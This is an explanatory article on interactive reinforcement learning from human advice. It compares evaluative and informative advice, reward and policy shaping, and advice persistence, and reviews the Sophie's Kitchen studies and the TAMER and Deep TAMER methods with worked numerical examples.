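# Learning from human advice in interactive reinforcement learning: evaluative and informative advice, and how long advice should last

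## The learning agent, the trainer and the two kinds of advice

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward, which is higher when things go well. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to supply examples of correct behaviour. But the agent may need a very large number of attempts, and that number grows quickly with the size of the task.

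Interactive reinforcement learning aims to cut that number by letting a person help. A trainer watches the agent while it learns and can at any moment judge what it has just done or tell it what to do. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) calls this interactive assistance. It contrasts this with planned assistance, where a designer builds in some knowledge before training starts, such as a rule that a robot footballer should move towards the ball. An interactive trainer can respond to whatever the agent is getting wrong without having foreseen it, but has to watch the agent to do so. The two quantities that matter throughout are therefore how much sooner the agent learns with help and how much work the trainer has to do.

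### The agent on its own

The mountain car is a standard small test problem. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is weaker than gravity, so it can't drive straight up. It has to climb part of the left slope and use the momentum from coming back down to get further up the right one, repeating this if necessary.

The state is what the agent observes at a given moment. Here it is two numbers, the car's position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). The agent's three actions are to push the car left, push it right, or do nothing. Every step earns a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top, where the reward is 0, so the fastest climb earns the highest total reward. An episode is one attempt, which starts on the valley floor and ends when the car reaches the top or the attempt hits a limit such as 1,000 steps.

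A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The best policy for the mountain car is to push in the direction the car is already moving, or in either direction if it is standing still. A person can understand this in a minute, but the agent has to learn it from a long series of rewards of −1.

Textbooks describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward one step away counts in full, the next counts γ times as much, the one after that γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a state with ten more steps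 ahead of it, each with a reward of −1, is worth about −6.5. A state with fifty such steps ahead is worth about −9.95, and one with a hundred is worth almost exactly −10. States far from the goal therefore have nearly equal values, even when some are much farther away than others.

Q-learning, the algorithm in many of the experiments on advice, keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

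Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate and the value stored in the table. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the stored value in one update.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, divided position and velocity into 20 bins each because a table needs a finite number of rows. This gives 400 states and, with three actions, 1,200 entries. They started every entry at 0 and set α to 0.25 and γ to 0.9. Suppose the agent pushes left in a state it has never visited and lands in another new one. The entry moves from 0 to 0.25 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.25. The two untried actions still have values of 0,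 so the agent will prefer one of them on its next visit to that state. Zero is an optimistic starting value in a task where almost every reward is negative, and it leads the agent to try new actions.

The agent also needs some randomness in its choices, or it may keep repeating the first action that works tolerably well. Under ε-greedy choice, it takes the action with the highest Q value most of the time and, with a small probability ε, a random one. Bignold and colleagues used ε = 0.1, or one step in ten. A common alternative, softmax choice, makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its Q value, so the agent chooses actions with higher Q values more often but can still choose any action.

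Other algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of how good each state is, called the critic. When a step turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm raises the actor's probability of taking that action. A related quantity, the advantage, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

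None of this helps much at the start. Until the car first reaches the top, every step earns the same reward of −1, so the table records little more than how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Brief advice from someone who understands momentum could save the agent a lot of exploration.

### What the trainer says and what the agent does with it

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) divides a trainer's help into two kinds. Evaluative advice judges something the agent has already done, such as by saying "good" or "bad" or giving a score. Informative advice tells the agent what to do, such as "now push right", or gives it a rule, such as "if the car is moving right, push right".

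Methods also differ in how the agent uses the advice. Reward shaping uses advice to modify the reward from which the agent learns. Policy shaping uses it to change the agent's choice of action directly, without changing the reward. Papers often treat "evaluative" as a synonym for reward shaping and "informative" as a synonym for policy shaping. These pairings are common but not necessary, as the mountain car example shows.

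| What the trainer says | Use by reward shaping | Use by policy shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative: "That push left was wrong" | Subtract 1 from the reward for that step | Lower the chance of pushing left in that state |
| Informative: "Push right" | Add a bonus to the reward if the agent pushes right | Push right on this step, whatever the table recommends |

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), reports published systems for all four combinations. It also distinguishes two finer cases. In value shaping, advice changes the Q values. In decision biasing, advice determines the current action but changes nothing stored, so the agent learns only from what happens next. The bottom right cell of the table is an example of decision biasing, which counts here as a form of policy shaping.

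Adding advice to the reward can change which behaviour earns the most. In their 2022 experiment, Bignold and colleagues added 1 to the reward when the trainer approved of an action and subtracted 1 when the trainer disapproved. In the earlier example of the first push left in a new state, with α = 0.25, the reward without advice is −1 and the entry falls to −0.25. Disapproval makes the reward −2 and the entry −0.5, while approval makes the reward 0 and leaves the entry unchanged. If the trainer approves of every step, the praise cancels the penalty for each step, and a car that rolls back and forth for ever collects the same total as one that reaches the top. If praise added 2 instead of 1, rolling back and forth would earn more. Najar and Chetouani call such traps positive circuits and treat them as a weakness of reward shaping itself, whichever kind of advice supplies the rewards.

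They see a related difficulty in value shaping. A Q value takes into account how far away the goal is, while a trainer's "good" usually applies to one action in one place and includes no such estimate, so adding them combines two different kinds of quantity. Overall, they judge that policy shaping has performed better than the alternatives. This judgement is about how the agent uses advice, not which kind of advice a trainer should give.

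### Finer divisions

Evaluative and informative advice are broad categories, and other researchers divide advice differently. Najar and Chetouani define advice as anything a trainer can communicate without performing the task, which distinguishes it from demonstration. They then divide it by whether its meaning depends on when the trainer gives it.

General advice can be understood apart from the state in which it is given. It may be a constraint on the task, an if-then rule or a step-by-step plan, and the trainer can usually write it down before learning begins. Contextual advice makes sense only in the state where it occurs. For example, "push right" is useless unless the agent knows when to push. Contextual advice about the future is called guidance. In the narrow sense, guidance limits the choice to a few actions, and its most specific form, a contextual instruction, names just one. Contextual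 advice about the past is called feedback. Evaluative feedback grades the action, while corrective feedback implies that the action was wrong and supplies the right one.

Most of this fits easily into the two kinds. Evaluative feedback is evaluative advice, while guidance, instructions and if-then rules are informative. Corrective feedback, such as "You should have pushed right", is harder to classify because it judges a past step but also recommends an action. It belongs with informative advice because it states what the agent should do, though it arrives too late for the step it concerns.

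Najar and Chetouani also arrange these forms along a line from exploration to control, with an agent learning alone at one end and an agent following demonstrations at the other. Evaluative feedback is near the exploration end, because the agent still has to try the right action before anyone can praise it. Instructions are much closer to the control end. They note that more control generally means more load on the teacher.

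A more recent scheme, in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), classifies feedback along nine dimensions, based on a survey of 141 papers. The most relevant dimension here is intent. A person may mean to evaluate, instruct or describe, or may not mean to teach at all, as when someone grimaces at a robot's cleaning. Advice on a single action falls under "instruct" and rules fall under "describe", so the scheme separates two kinds of advice that the older term "informative" covers. That seems sensible, because telling a driver to turn left is rather different from explaining the rules of the road.

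Their scheme also separates absolute feedback ("that was bad") from relative feedback ("that was worse than last time"). Feedback may concern behaviour the person has observed or a hypothetical case, and the person may volunteer it or give it on request. Another dimension is the size of the choice set, meaning how many different answers the person could have given, which matters for the information argument below. A yes or no about one push is evaluative, absolute, about observed behaviour, and drawn from a set of two.

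Comparing recorded behaviours, a method familiar from the training of language models, is also evaluative. In that method, a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, while a trainer in the sense used here reacts to single decisions as the agent makes them. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe this set-up in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

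### How much a piece of advice carries

One argument for preferring recommendations is that they can carry more information. A yes or no picks out one of two possibilities, so it carries at most 1 bit, while a recommendation picks out one of n actions and carries at most log₂ n bits. Bignold and colleagues give the example of eight actions in their 2022 paper, where the maximum is 3 bits.

Both figures are maximums. A trainer who says yes nine times in ten conveys less than half a bit per answer on average, because the answers are mostly predictable. If half of the yes answers and half of the no answers are wrong, they convey no information.

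For an untrained agent, the gap in information between a recommendation and a judgement may be wider than 3 to 1. Suppose that one of eight actions is best, the agent has no idea which, and the trainer is always truthful. A recommendation identifies the best action, which gives the agent 3 bits of information. A judgement identifies it only when the answer is "yes", which happens an eighth of the time if the agent chooses blindly, while a "no" rules out one action and leaves seven. Averaged over both answers, a judgement gives about 0.54 bits. Later in training, when the agent has narrowed the choice to two plausible actions, a judgement on one of them gives as much information as a recommendation.

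The mountain car has three actions, so a recommendation can carry at most about 1.6 bits, not much more than the 1 bit of a yes-or-no judgement. In the 2022 experiment, the trainers who gave informative advice could name only left or right, so each of their messages also carried at most 1 bit. The bit count alone gives little reason to expect one group to do better, and any difference between the groups needs some other explanation.

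Bignold and colleagues apply the argument to an earlier comparison by Griffith and colleagues between Advise and TAMER, a method that learns from a trainer's approval or disapproval. They describe Advise as informative, with the trainer recommending an action, and suggest that its larger messages may have biased the result in its favour. But Najar and Chetouani class Advise as evaluative feedback used by policy shaping, which fits a method that works from "right" and "wrong" labels. If Najar and Chetouani are right, the comparison was between two ways of using the same kind of advice, and it is poor evidence that recommending actions works better than judging them.

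Informative advice carries more information, but evaluative advice is usually said to be easier to give. Bignold and colleagues argue that a person giving evaluative advice need not know how to solve the task and only has to recognise whether an action turned out well. A person giving informative advice needs to know the right action beforehand, and the effort rises with the number of states and actions. Zhang and colleagues compare the person giving evaluative advice to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's performance but can still give useful feedback on it. Evaluative advice is also easier for the programmer to handle, because a yes or no is easily turned into a number, whereas with informative advice someone has to tell the system which action each word or gesture stands for.

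How much less knowledge a trainer needs to judge an action than to recommend one depends on the task. If an agent drops a cup, anyone can see the mistake. In the mountain car task, a push to the left moves the car away from its goal but may still be right, and its benefit comes many steps later. A trainer judging that push correctly needs the same rule about momentum as a trainer recommending it, so judging takes about as much knowledge as recommending. In the 2022 experiment, the people who recommended actions were nearly twice as accurate as the people who judged them.

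### How long advice lasts

Most systems use a piece of advice once and then discard it, whether it is evaluative or informative. If the agent returns to the same state, the trainer has to repeat the advice. In their 2020 framework, Bignold and colleagues call this an immediate model, in contrast to a retained model, which stores advice for later. They argue that storing advice makes sense when asking for it again takes more effort than remembering it. This is nearly always the case with a human trainer.

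An agent can use advice once or keep and reuse it, which is called persistence. If it uses "push right" once, the advice affects one step of one episode. If it reuses the advice in the same state, the advice applies whenever the car returns to that combination of position and velocity, one of the 400 bins. The agent can also reuse advice in similar states, but then either the trainer or the agent has to decide which states are similar. The trainer can attach a condition to the advice, which makes it a rule. On the mountain car, two rules, one for each direction of travel, cover every state in which the car is moving. Alternatively, the agent can work out the similarity itself. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) describes an agent that keeps a recommendation and applies it again when it reaches a similar state.

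The longer an agent keeps advice, the more good advice helps and bad advice hurts, because the agent applies it more often. A mistaken "push left" wastes about one step if the agent forgets it at once. If the agent keeps the advice, it repeats the mistake every time it returns to that state, and if it generalises the advice, it also makes the mistake in states the trainer didn't have in mind. Bignold and colleagues point out that an agent that always obeys stored advice also never discovers anything better, so they have it rely less on that advice as it learns.

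### Counting the benefit and the cost

The main measure of benefit is sample efficiency, which is how little experience of the environment the agent needs to reach a given performance. Experimenters usually count steps or episodes, or plot reward against them.

The trainer's effort is measured in interactions, where one interaction is one occasion on which the trainer gives advice. Reusing stored advice adds nothing to the count, so persistent advice can appear to require little effort. Advice availability is the share of opportunities at which the trainer gives advice, and advice accuracy is the share of that advice that agrees with the best action for the state. If an episode lasts 200 steps and the trainer gives advice on 50 of them, 40 times correctly, there are 50 interactions, availability is 25 per cent and accuracy is 80 per cent. If the agent then reuses that advice 300 times, there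 are still 50 interactions.

The number of interactions can be a misleading measure of how engaged a trainer is. On a task that ends at a goal, an agent that learns fast has shorter episodes, which give its trainer fewer chances to offer advice. An engaged trainer with a fast learner may therefore record fewer interactions than an unengaged trainer with a slow one. For this reason, Bignold and colleagues looked at the rate of interaction as well as the number. They also recorded how long each interaction took, since naming an action may take longer than approving of one. Time still doesn't measure tedium, and they cite earlier studies in which people grew bored and frustrated when a learning program kept asking them questions, and some lost track of what they were teaching.

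Accuracy is also hard to measure. To score advice, an experimenter must know the best action in every state, which means having already solved the task. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from problems as small as the mountain car.

Another reason is convenience, because on a small problem a program can stand in for the trainer. Bignold and colleagues built such simulated trainers for their 2021 study. At each step, the program gives advice with a fixed probability, which sets its availability. A second fixed probability, that of replacing the correct action with a wrong one, sets its accuracy. The experimenters could then repeat each experiment a hundred times, which human volunteers would not tolerate.

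But a program of this kind makes mistakes and falls silent at random, which people don't do. Metz and colleagues observe that a person's silence may mean agreement, particularly when the person is free to speak or not. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites studies in which simulated and human trainers produced different results, and calls for more work on what sets human feedback apart. It also gives an example of success on a small task that didn't carry over to another. Reward shaping worked well in a simple grid world, and all types of users found it easy, but even expert users could not make the same way of using human knowledge work on a version of the video game Super Mario.

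## Trainers who used rewards as guidance in the Sophie's Kitchen studies

Several early systems let a person supply the agent's reward, on the assumption that each reward would be a judgement of what the agent had just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), from the MIT Media Lab, tested that assumption with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which players train a simulated robot cook to bake a cake. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), describes the same experiment and later versions of the game.

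### The kitchen and the reward slider

The agent, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. The agent can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it holds on another one, and it can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, it has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One workable sequence takes 28 actions. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each, so it is much larger than the mountain car problem.

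Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the episode with a reward of −1. Every other step short of the goal gives a reward of −0.04. The agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. With that discount factor, a reward of 1 for the finished cake is worth only about 0.0004 at the first of the 28 actions, so rewards along the way matter a lot.

Players could give rewards at any time by dragging the mouse. Dragging up made a green bar for a positive reward, and dragging down made a red bar for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent kept acting whether or not it received a reward. Players could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The researchers logged these object rewards to find out what players meant by them, but the learning algorithm treated them like any other reward.

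Eighteen people from the campus took part and rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which is rather high for a study of ordinary users. The instructions explained that they could not tell Sophie what to do, only send feedback. They trained the agent until they thought it could bake the cake alone, and their pay depended partly on how well it then did. Seventeen succeeded, though according to *Sophie’s Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab web page about the project, their strategies greatly affected how long it took. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

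### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the agent was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that the agent was earning more praise as it improved.

Some players said in interviews that they thought positive feedback would work better. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were treating the agent as a social being that needed encouragement. When a later version of the game added a button for general encouragement, people used the reward channel less to encourage the agent, which fits this explanation.

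They also suggest that criticism may have seemed useless to players. When a player punishes a Q-learning agent, a number in its table changes but the agent doesn't visibly react. Thomaz therefore built a version that also reversed its last action, where possible, after a reward below −0.25, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. She tested it online with 97 people on a shorter version of the task. Failed episodes fell from 6.9 to 4.4 on average, although the 12% fall in total actions was not statistically significant. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, likewise treat criticism as partly about what the agent should do next. This is a useful way to handle negative rewards, but the improvement in learning doesn't explain why people give so few of them.

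The bias has also appeared in other studies, including the later mountain car trial by Bignold and colleagues, where 66.22% of evaluative advice was positive. Surplus praise can create the positive circuits that Najar and Chetouani warn of. Players in the kitchen gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. If all of those had been at full strength, the surplus praise would have been worth about 0.26 per action after the step penalty. An endless run of such actions would have a discounted value of about 1.06, slightly more than an immediate reward of 1 for finishing the cake. However, players could give smaller rewards and stop praising an agent that was going in circles, and nearly all of them did get the agent to finish the cake.

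### Players adapted to what they saw

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, until many players were giving about one reward for every action. The researchers had expected players to tire of giving rewards, as people had in earlier work. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many said the agent improved in sudden stages, which is a fair description of Q-learning here, because the effects of earlier updates often show only when the agent starts again after a failure.

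Many players tried object rewards early on but gave them up because the rewards "did not seem to be working". The players were right, since clicking on an object did not affect what the agent learned.

So people with no particular knowledge of the algorithm can form a workable idea of how it behaves. But these players gave more rewards as training went on, and Thomaz and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. Training was also a lot of work, because a trainer who responds to three actions out of four has to watch almost continuously.

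### Rewards for what should happen next

Object rewards were of no use to the agent, but they showed how players were using rewards. A player who meant them as judgements should have given them for the object the agent had just used. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards were for that object.

The researchers also looked at rewards that players attached to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No sensible way of making a cake involves an empty bowl or tray on the shelf after the starting position, so they interpreted a positive reward there as a request to pick the object up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. Some said in interviews that they were indicating which object the agent should use next, while others said they hadn't understood what object rewards meant to the agent.

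This is good evidence that most players tried to use rewards as guidance. It is weaker evidence of how often people do so in general, because it counts players rather than the share of their rewards that were meant as guidance. The interface may also have encouraged this use. Clicking on a bowl is a natural way to ask someone to pick it up, and the instructions described the click as telling Sophie what the message was about. On the other hand, a player could have given an ordinary reward in anticipation, and the log would not distinguish it from a judgement of the last action.

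A small example shows the damage. Suppose that every Q value starts at 0 and that the player's reward is added to the step penalty. At the start of an episode the agent picks up the flour. The player wants it to take the bowl first, so she clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1, meaning "go to the bowl". The algorithm credits the reward to the action the agent has just taken:

Q(start, pick up flour) ← 0 + 0.3 × [(−0.04 + 1) + 0.75 × 0 − 0] = 0.288

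The entry for picking up the bowl is still 0, so the agent will favour the flour at the start of the next episode, which is what the player was trying to change. If she had sent nothing, the entry for the flour would have fallen to −0.012 and the agent would have preferred something else.

If she never rewards that action again, and the best value in the next state remains 0, the agent has to pick up the flour six more times before the entry drops below 0. A reward of −1 the next time would correct the entry at once, to about −0.11. But the player would have to notice the mistake and criticise it, and these players criticised less readily than they praised.

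### A separate channel for guidance

In a second paper with the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the game so that players could give guidance as well as rewards. The left mouse button still sent rewards, but no longer object rewards, and the right button marked an object with a yellow square. Before each action, the agent paused for 1.5 seconds. If the player marked an object, the agent chose at random among the available actions involving that object. Otherwise, it chose from its Q values as before.

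Marking an object is informative advice, used through policy shaping. It doesn't always identify a single action, but at the start of an episode the agent's hands are empty and everything is on the shelf, so the only thing it can do with a marked bowl is pick it up. If the player then sends a reward of 1, the 0.288 from the earlier example goes to the right entry.

Because this is decision biasing, the guidance itself doesn't change any values in the table. If the player marks the bowl and then sends no reward, the entry for picking it up falls to −0.012, and the agent is slightly less likely to pick it up without guidance next time.

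Thomaz recruited more people to play with both channels and compared their game logs with those of a group that had only rewards. Judging by the statistical tests, there were 28 people in total. Every difference in the table was significant at the 1% level on a one-tailed test.

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
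| Actions | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed episodes | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Failed episodes before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 41% |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% |

These are large effects for such a simple change. The agent also spent more of its time in states on or near an efficient route to the cake, 72% compared with 60%.

The drop in failures before the first success is probably the most reliable result, because the totals may depend partly on when players chose to stop. Subtracting failures from total episodes leaves 9.6 episodes per player in which the agent baked the cake with rewards only, and 2.8 with guidance. These successful episodes account for about half of the reduction in total episodes. The agent may have needed less practice after a guided success, or guided players may have decided sooner that it was ready.

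The comparison supports offering guidance alongside rewards. It doesn't show whether informative advice is better than evaluative advice, because both groups gave rewards and nobody trained the agent with guidance alone. Guidance directly narrowed the agent's choices and also gave players another way to make requests that would otherwise have corrupted the rewards, but the comparison doesn't show how much each effect helped. The guided players were also recruited separately, so the two groups may have differed in other respects.

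### What the guidance cost

Fewer actions don't necessarily mean less work for the trainer, who may now send two messages per action. Thomaz's own training sessions allow a rough comparison of the work involved. She trained ten agents with rewards only and ten with both rewards and guidance, on a simplified version of the task. She gave a reward after every action in both conditions, and in the guidance condition she also marked the desired object at every opportunity. The average number of actions fell from 151.5 to 92.6 with guidance.

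In the 28-action sequence, 18 actions involve an object and the rest are turns. If she marked an object on about the same share of steps in training, she sent around 60 guidance messages on top of some 93 rewards, or about 150 messages in all. On this estimate, the agent learned from 39% less experience, but she sent almost exactly as many messages as she had with rewards alone. At 1.5 seconds each, the pauses would also add about nine minutes to the 368 actions of an average guided player.

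A trainer who can see when the agent is undecided could save effort by guiding it only then. In an online version, Thomaz made the agent look for one second at the object of each action it was considering, so that a long series of glances showed that it had several equally good options. Players then gave a modestly larger share of their guidance when the agent could use it. The share given when there were three or more equally good options rose from 36% to 48%, while the share given when there were three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. The categories overlap because both include cases with exactly three options.

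Trainers can also judge an action before it happens if the agent signals its intention. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of the TAMER method with two extra buttons for this purpose. The trainer uses one pair of buttons to judge the agent's work on the task and the other to judge behaviour that signals its next action.

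## Two ways to learn from a trainer's approval, TAMER and COACH

The algorithm behind Sophie's Kitchen treated every message from a player as a reward, to be added up and discounted like any other. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which the agent instead learns to predict what its trainer will approve of and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. COACH, published eight years later, builds on the finding that people may praise an action while the agent is bad at the task and criticise the same action once the agent has improved. If so, an agent that remembers old praise can choose the wrong action even if its trainer made no mistakes.

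### How TAMER works

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program turns each press into a number, h. It assumes that the trainer has a standard in mind, H(s, a), which gives a number for each action a in each state s. The agent can't observe this standard, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), from the key presses. This is supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. Each example is an action in a state, and its label is the trainer's response.

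At every step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the previous step. If so, it adjusts Ĥ so that the predicted approval is closer to the trainer's response. If not, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval in its current state.

The basic version does not explore at random. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer's disapproval eventually lowers that action's predicted value below that of another action, and the agent tries the other one instead. The agent behaves correctly as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer does, even if Ĥ doesn't match the trainer's numbers exactly.

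### Spreading one signal over several steps

In the mountain car task, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, while people need at least 200 milliseconds to react. By the time the trainer presses a key, the agent has acted again. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each signal among recent steps, in proportion to the chance that the trainer was reacting to each one.

For the mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 200 to 600 milliseconds. Each step lasts 150 milliseconds. Suppose that the trainer presses the approval key, sending +1, just as a step ends. That step gets no credit, because it began less than 200 milliseconds ago. The three steps before it share the credit. The earliest two lie wholly inside the 400-millisecond window, so each gets 150/400, or 0.375. The most recent of the three has only 100 milliseconds inside the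 window, so it gets 100/400, or 0.25.

The program calculates an error by subtracting the average prediction for these steps, weighted by credit, from the signal. It then changes each step's prediction by the learning rate, the error and that step's credit multiplied together. The table shows one update with a learning rate of 0.5, using assumed earlier predictions and a separate entry for each step.

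| Time before the key press | Credit | Predicted approval before | Predicted approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 450 ms | 0.375 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 450 to 300 ms | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 300 to 150 ms | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The weighted prediction was 0.2, so the error was 0.8. If the trainer had only the middle step in mind, the step before it received just as much credit by accident. Later signals will usually cover the middle action alongside different neighbouring actions, which helps the agent tell them apart, but it can't separate two actions that always occur together. Knox and Stone expected such misplaced credit to have little effect.

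However, TAMER credits a reward only to actions the agent has already taken. A player in Sophie's Kitchen who sent a reward meaning "go to the bowl" would therefore mislead a TAMER agent too.

### Why only immediate approval counts

A Q-learning agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already done this. A trainer who approves of pushing the mountain car to the left has considered where the push will lead, so the approval takes the action's long-term effects into account. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up future approval as well, and in Q-learning terms, TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0.

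This removes the incentive behind positive circuits, because a TAMER agent compares only the predicted approval of its currently available actions, without counting how often it could collect that approval.

But the agent then depends entirely on the trainer's foresight. A trainer who doesn't understand momentum may disapprove of every push away from the goal, and a TAMER agent has no other signal that could show she is wrong.

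### Results in Tetris and the mountain car

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on the mountain car task. The experimenters told the trainers nothing about how the agents learned. The agents did not learn from the tasks' own rewards, which Knox and Stone used only for scoring.

In Tetris, the player places falling pieces so that they fill and clear horizontal lines. The agent placed less than one piece a second, slowly enough for trainers to judge each placement. After two practice runs, agents in the third run cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. A rival method that also learned a value function averaged 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually did far better. One reached 586,103 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games and had learned almost nothing in the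 first 500.

The trainer's help therefore saved hundreds of games early on, but it didn't bring the agent near the best final performance. Training also took fairly little time. Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

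The gains in the mountain car were smaller. TAMER agents were compared with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, one tuned for total reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for about five episodes, after which the two were similar. Results also varied with the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. A background in computer science didn't seem to matter, since the four trainers without one did at least as well as the other fifteen, though four people are too few to settle the question.

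Trainers helped most at the start, and well-tuned agents learning alone did best after many trials, so combining the two was a natural step. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, added environmental reward after a period of human training, an approach known as TAMER+RL. A later system, DQN-TAMER, trains a TAMER agent and a deep Q-learning agent in parallel and chooses actions from a weighted average of their policies. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, described the best way to combine the two signals as an open problem. An agent that also learns from the environment has some chance of correcting for a trainer's mistakes.

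### What TAMER keeps

The original version of TAMER discards each key press after a single update, but the update stays in the model. When the trainer approves a push to the right, this changes how the agent acts the next time the car is in that state, with no further work for the trainer. The claim that earlier methods use advice once and then discard it is therefore only partly true of TAMER.

It also affects similar states. For the mountain car, Knox and Stone built Ĥ from overlapping bump-shaped functions spread across positions and velocities, so an update at one point also changes nearby predictions. In Tetris, the model weights several numbers that describe how a placement changes the board. Approval of one placement therefore raises the predicted approval of others that change the board in the same way, including on boards the trainer has never seen.

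A Q-learning agent that receives advice as reward also keeps a trace of it in its Q-table. But later rewards from the environment change those entries even when the trainer gives no advice, whereas only further advice can change a TAMER agent's model. When the Tetris trainers stopped giving advice, their agents kept playing with a fixed policy based on what the trainers had approved of. TAMER therefore already had a form of persistence, although it stored a generalisation from the advice rather than the individual judgements.

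### Deep TAMER and learned stand-ins for the trainer

The 2009 model was linear, meaning it multiplied hand-chosen features by weights and added up the results. This doesn't work well when the agent's only input is an image. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and tested it on the Atari 2600 game Bowling. The state was the two most recent screens, or 51,200 numbers, and the agent could move up, move down, bowl or do nothing.

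A trainer can't give enough feedback in 15 minutes to train a large network to process images. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the image-processing part beforehand, on screens from an agent acting at random. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, to reduce each state to 100 numbers. The trainer's feedback then only had to train a small network, with roughly 2,000 weights, that took these numbers as input.

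Deep TAMER also stores all the trainer's original signals in a replay buffer, along with the steps each might refer to, and repeatedly samples from the buffer. In the experiments, it updated the network from stored feedback every 10 steps, while a new signal arrived about every 25 steps, so the agent learned from old advice more than twice as often as from new advice. The advice persists in the full sense, though the agent reuses it to train its model rather than following it directly.

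Deep TAMER also compares each signal with the prediction for each recent step separately, whereas the original TAMER compares it with the weighted average of those predictions. In the earlier example, where the signal was +1, Deep TAMER's three errors would be 1, 0.6 and 0.8. Warnell and colleagues thought separate comparisons came closer to what a trainer means, since people usually judge particular actions.

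Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them. Another nine people used the original linear TAMER on the same screens, and their agents failed to learn a useful policy. Leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time also failed to learn one in 15 minutes, and several of them scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training.

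This is good evidence that people can teach a game better than they play it, but it comes from a single game, which the researchers picked partly because other methods did badly on it. The method also differed from the original TAMER in several ways, so comparing the two can't show how much replaying old feedback contributed.

Each trainer in the main experiment had to give the agents on the order of 1,000 signals, or about one a second for 15 minutes, which required nearly continuous attention for a short time.

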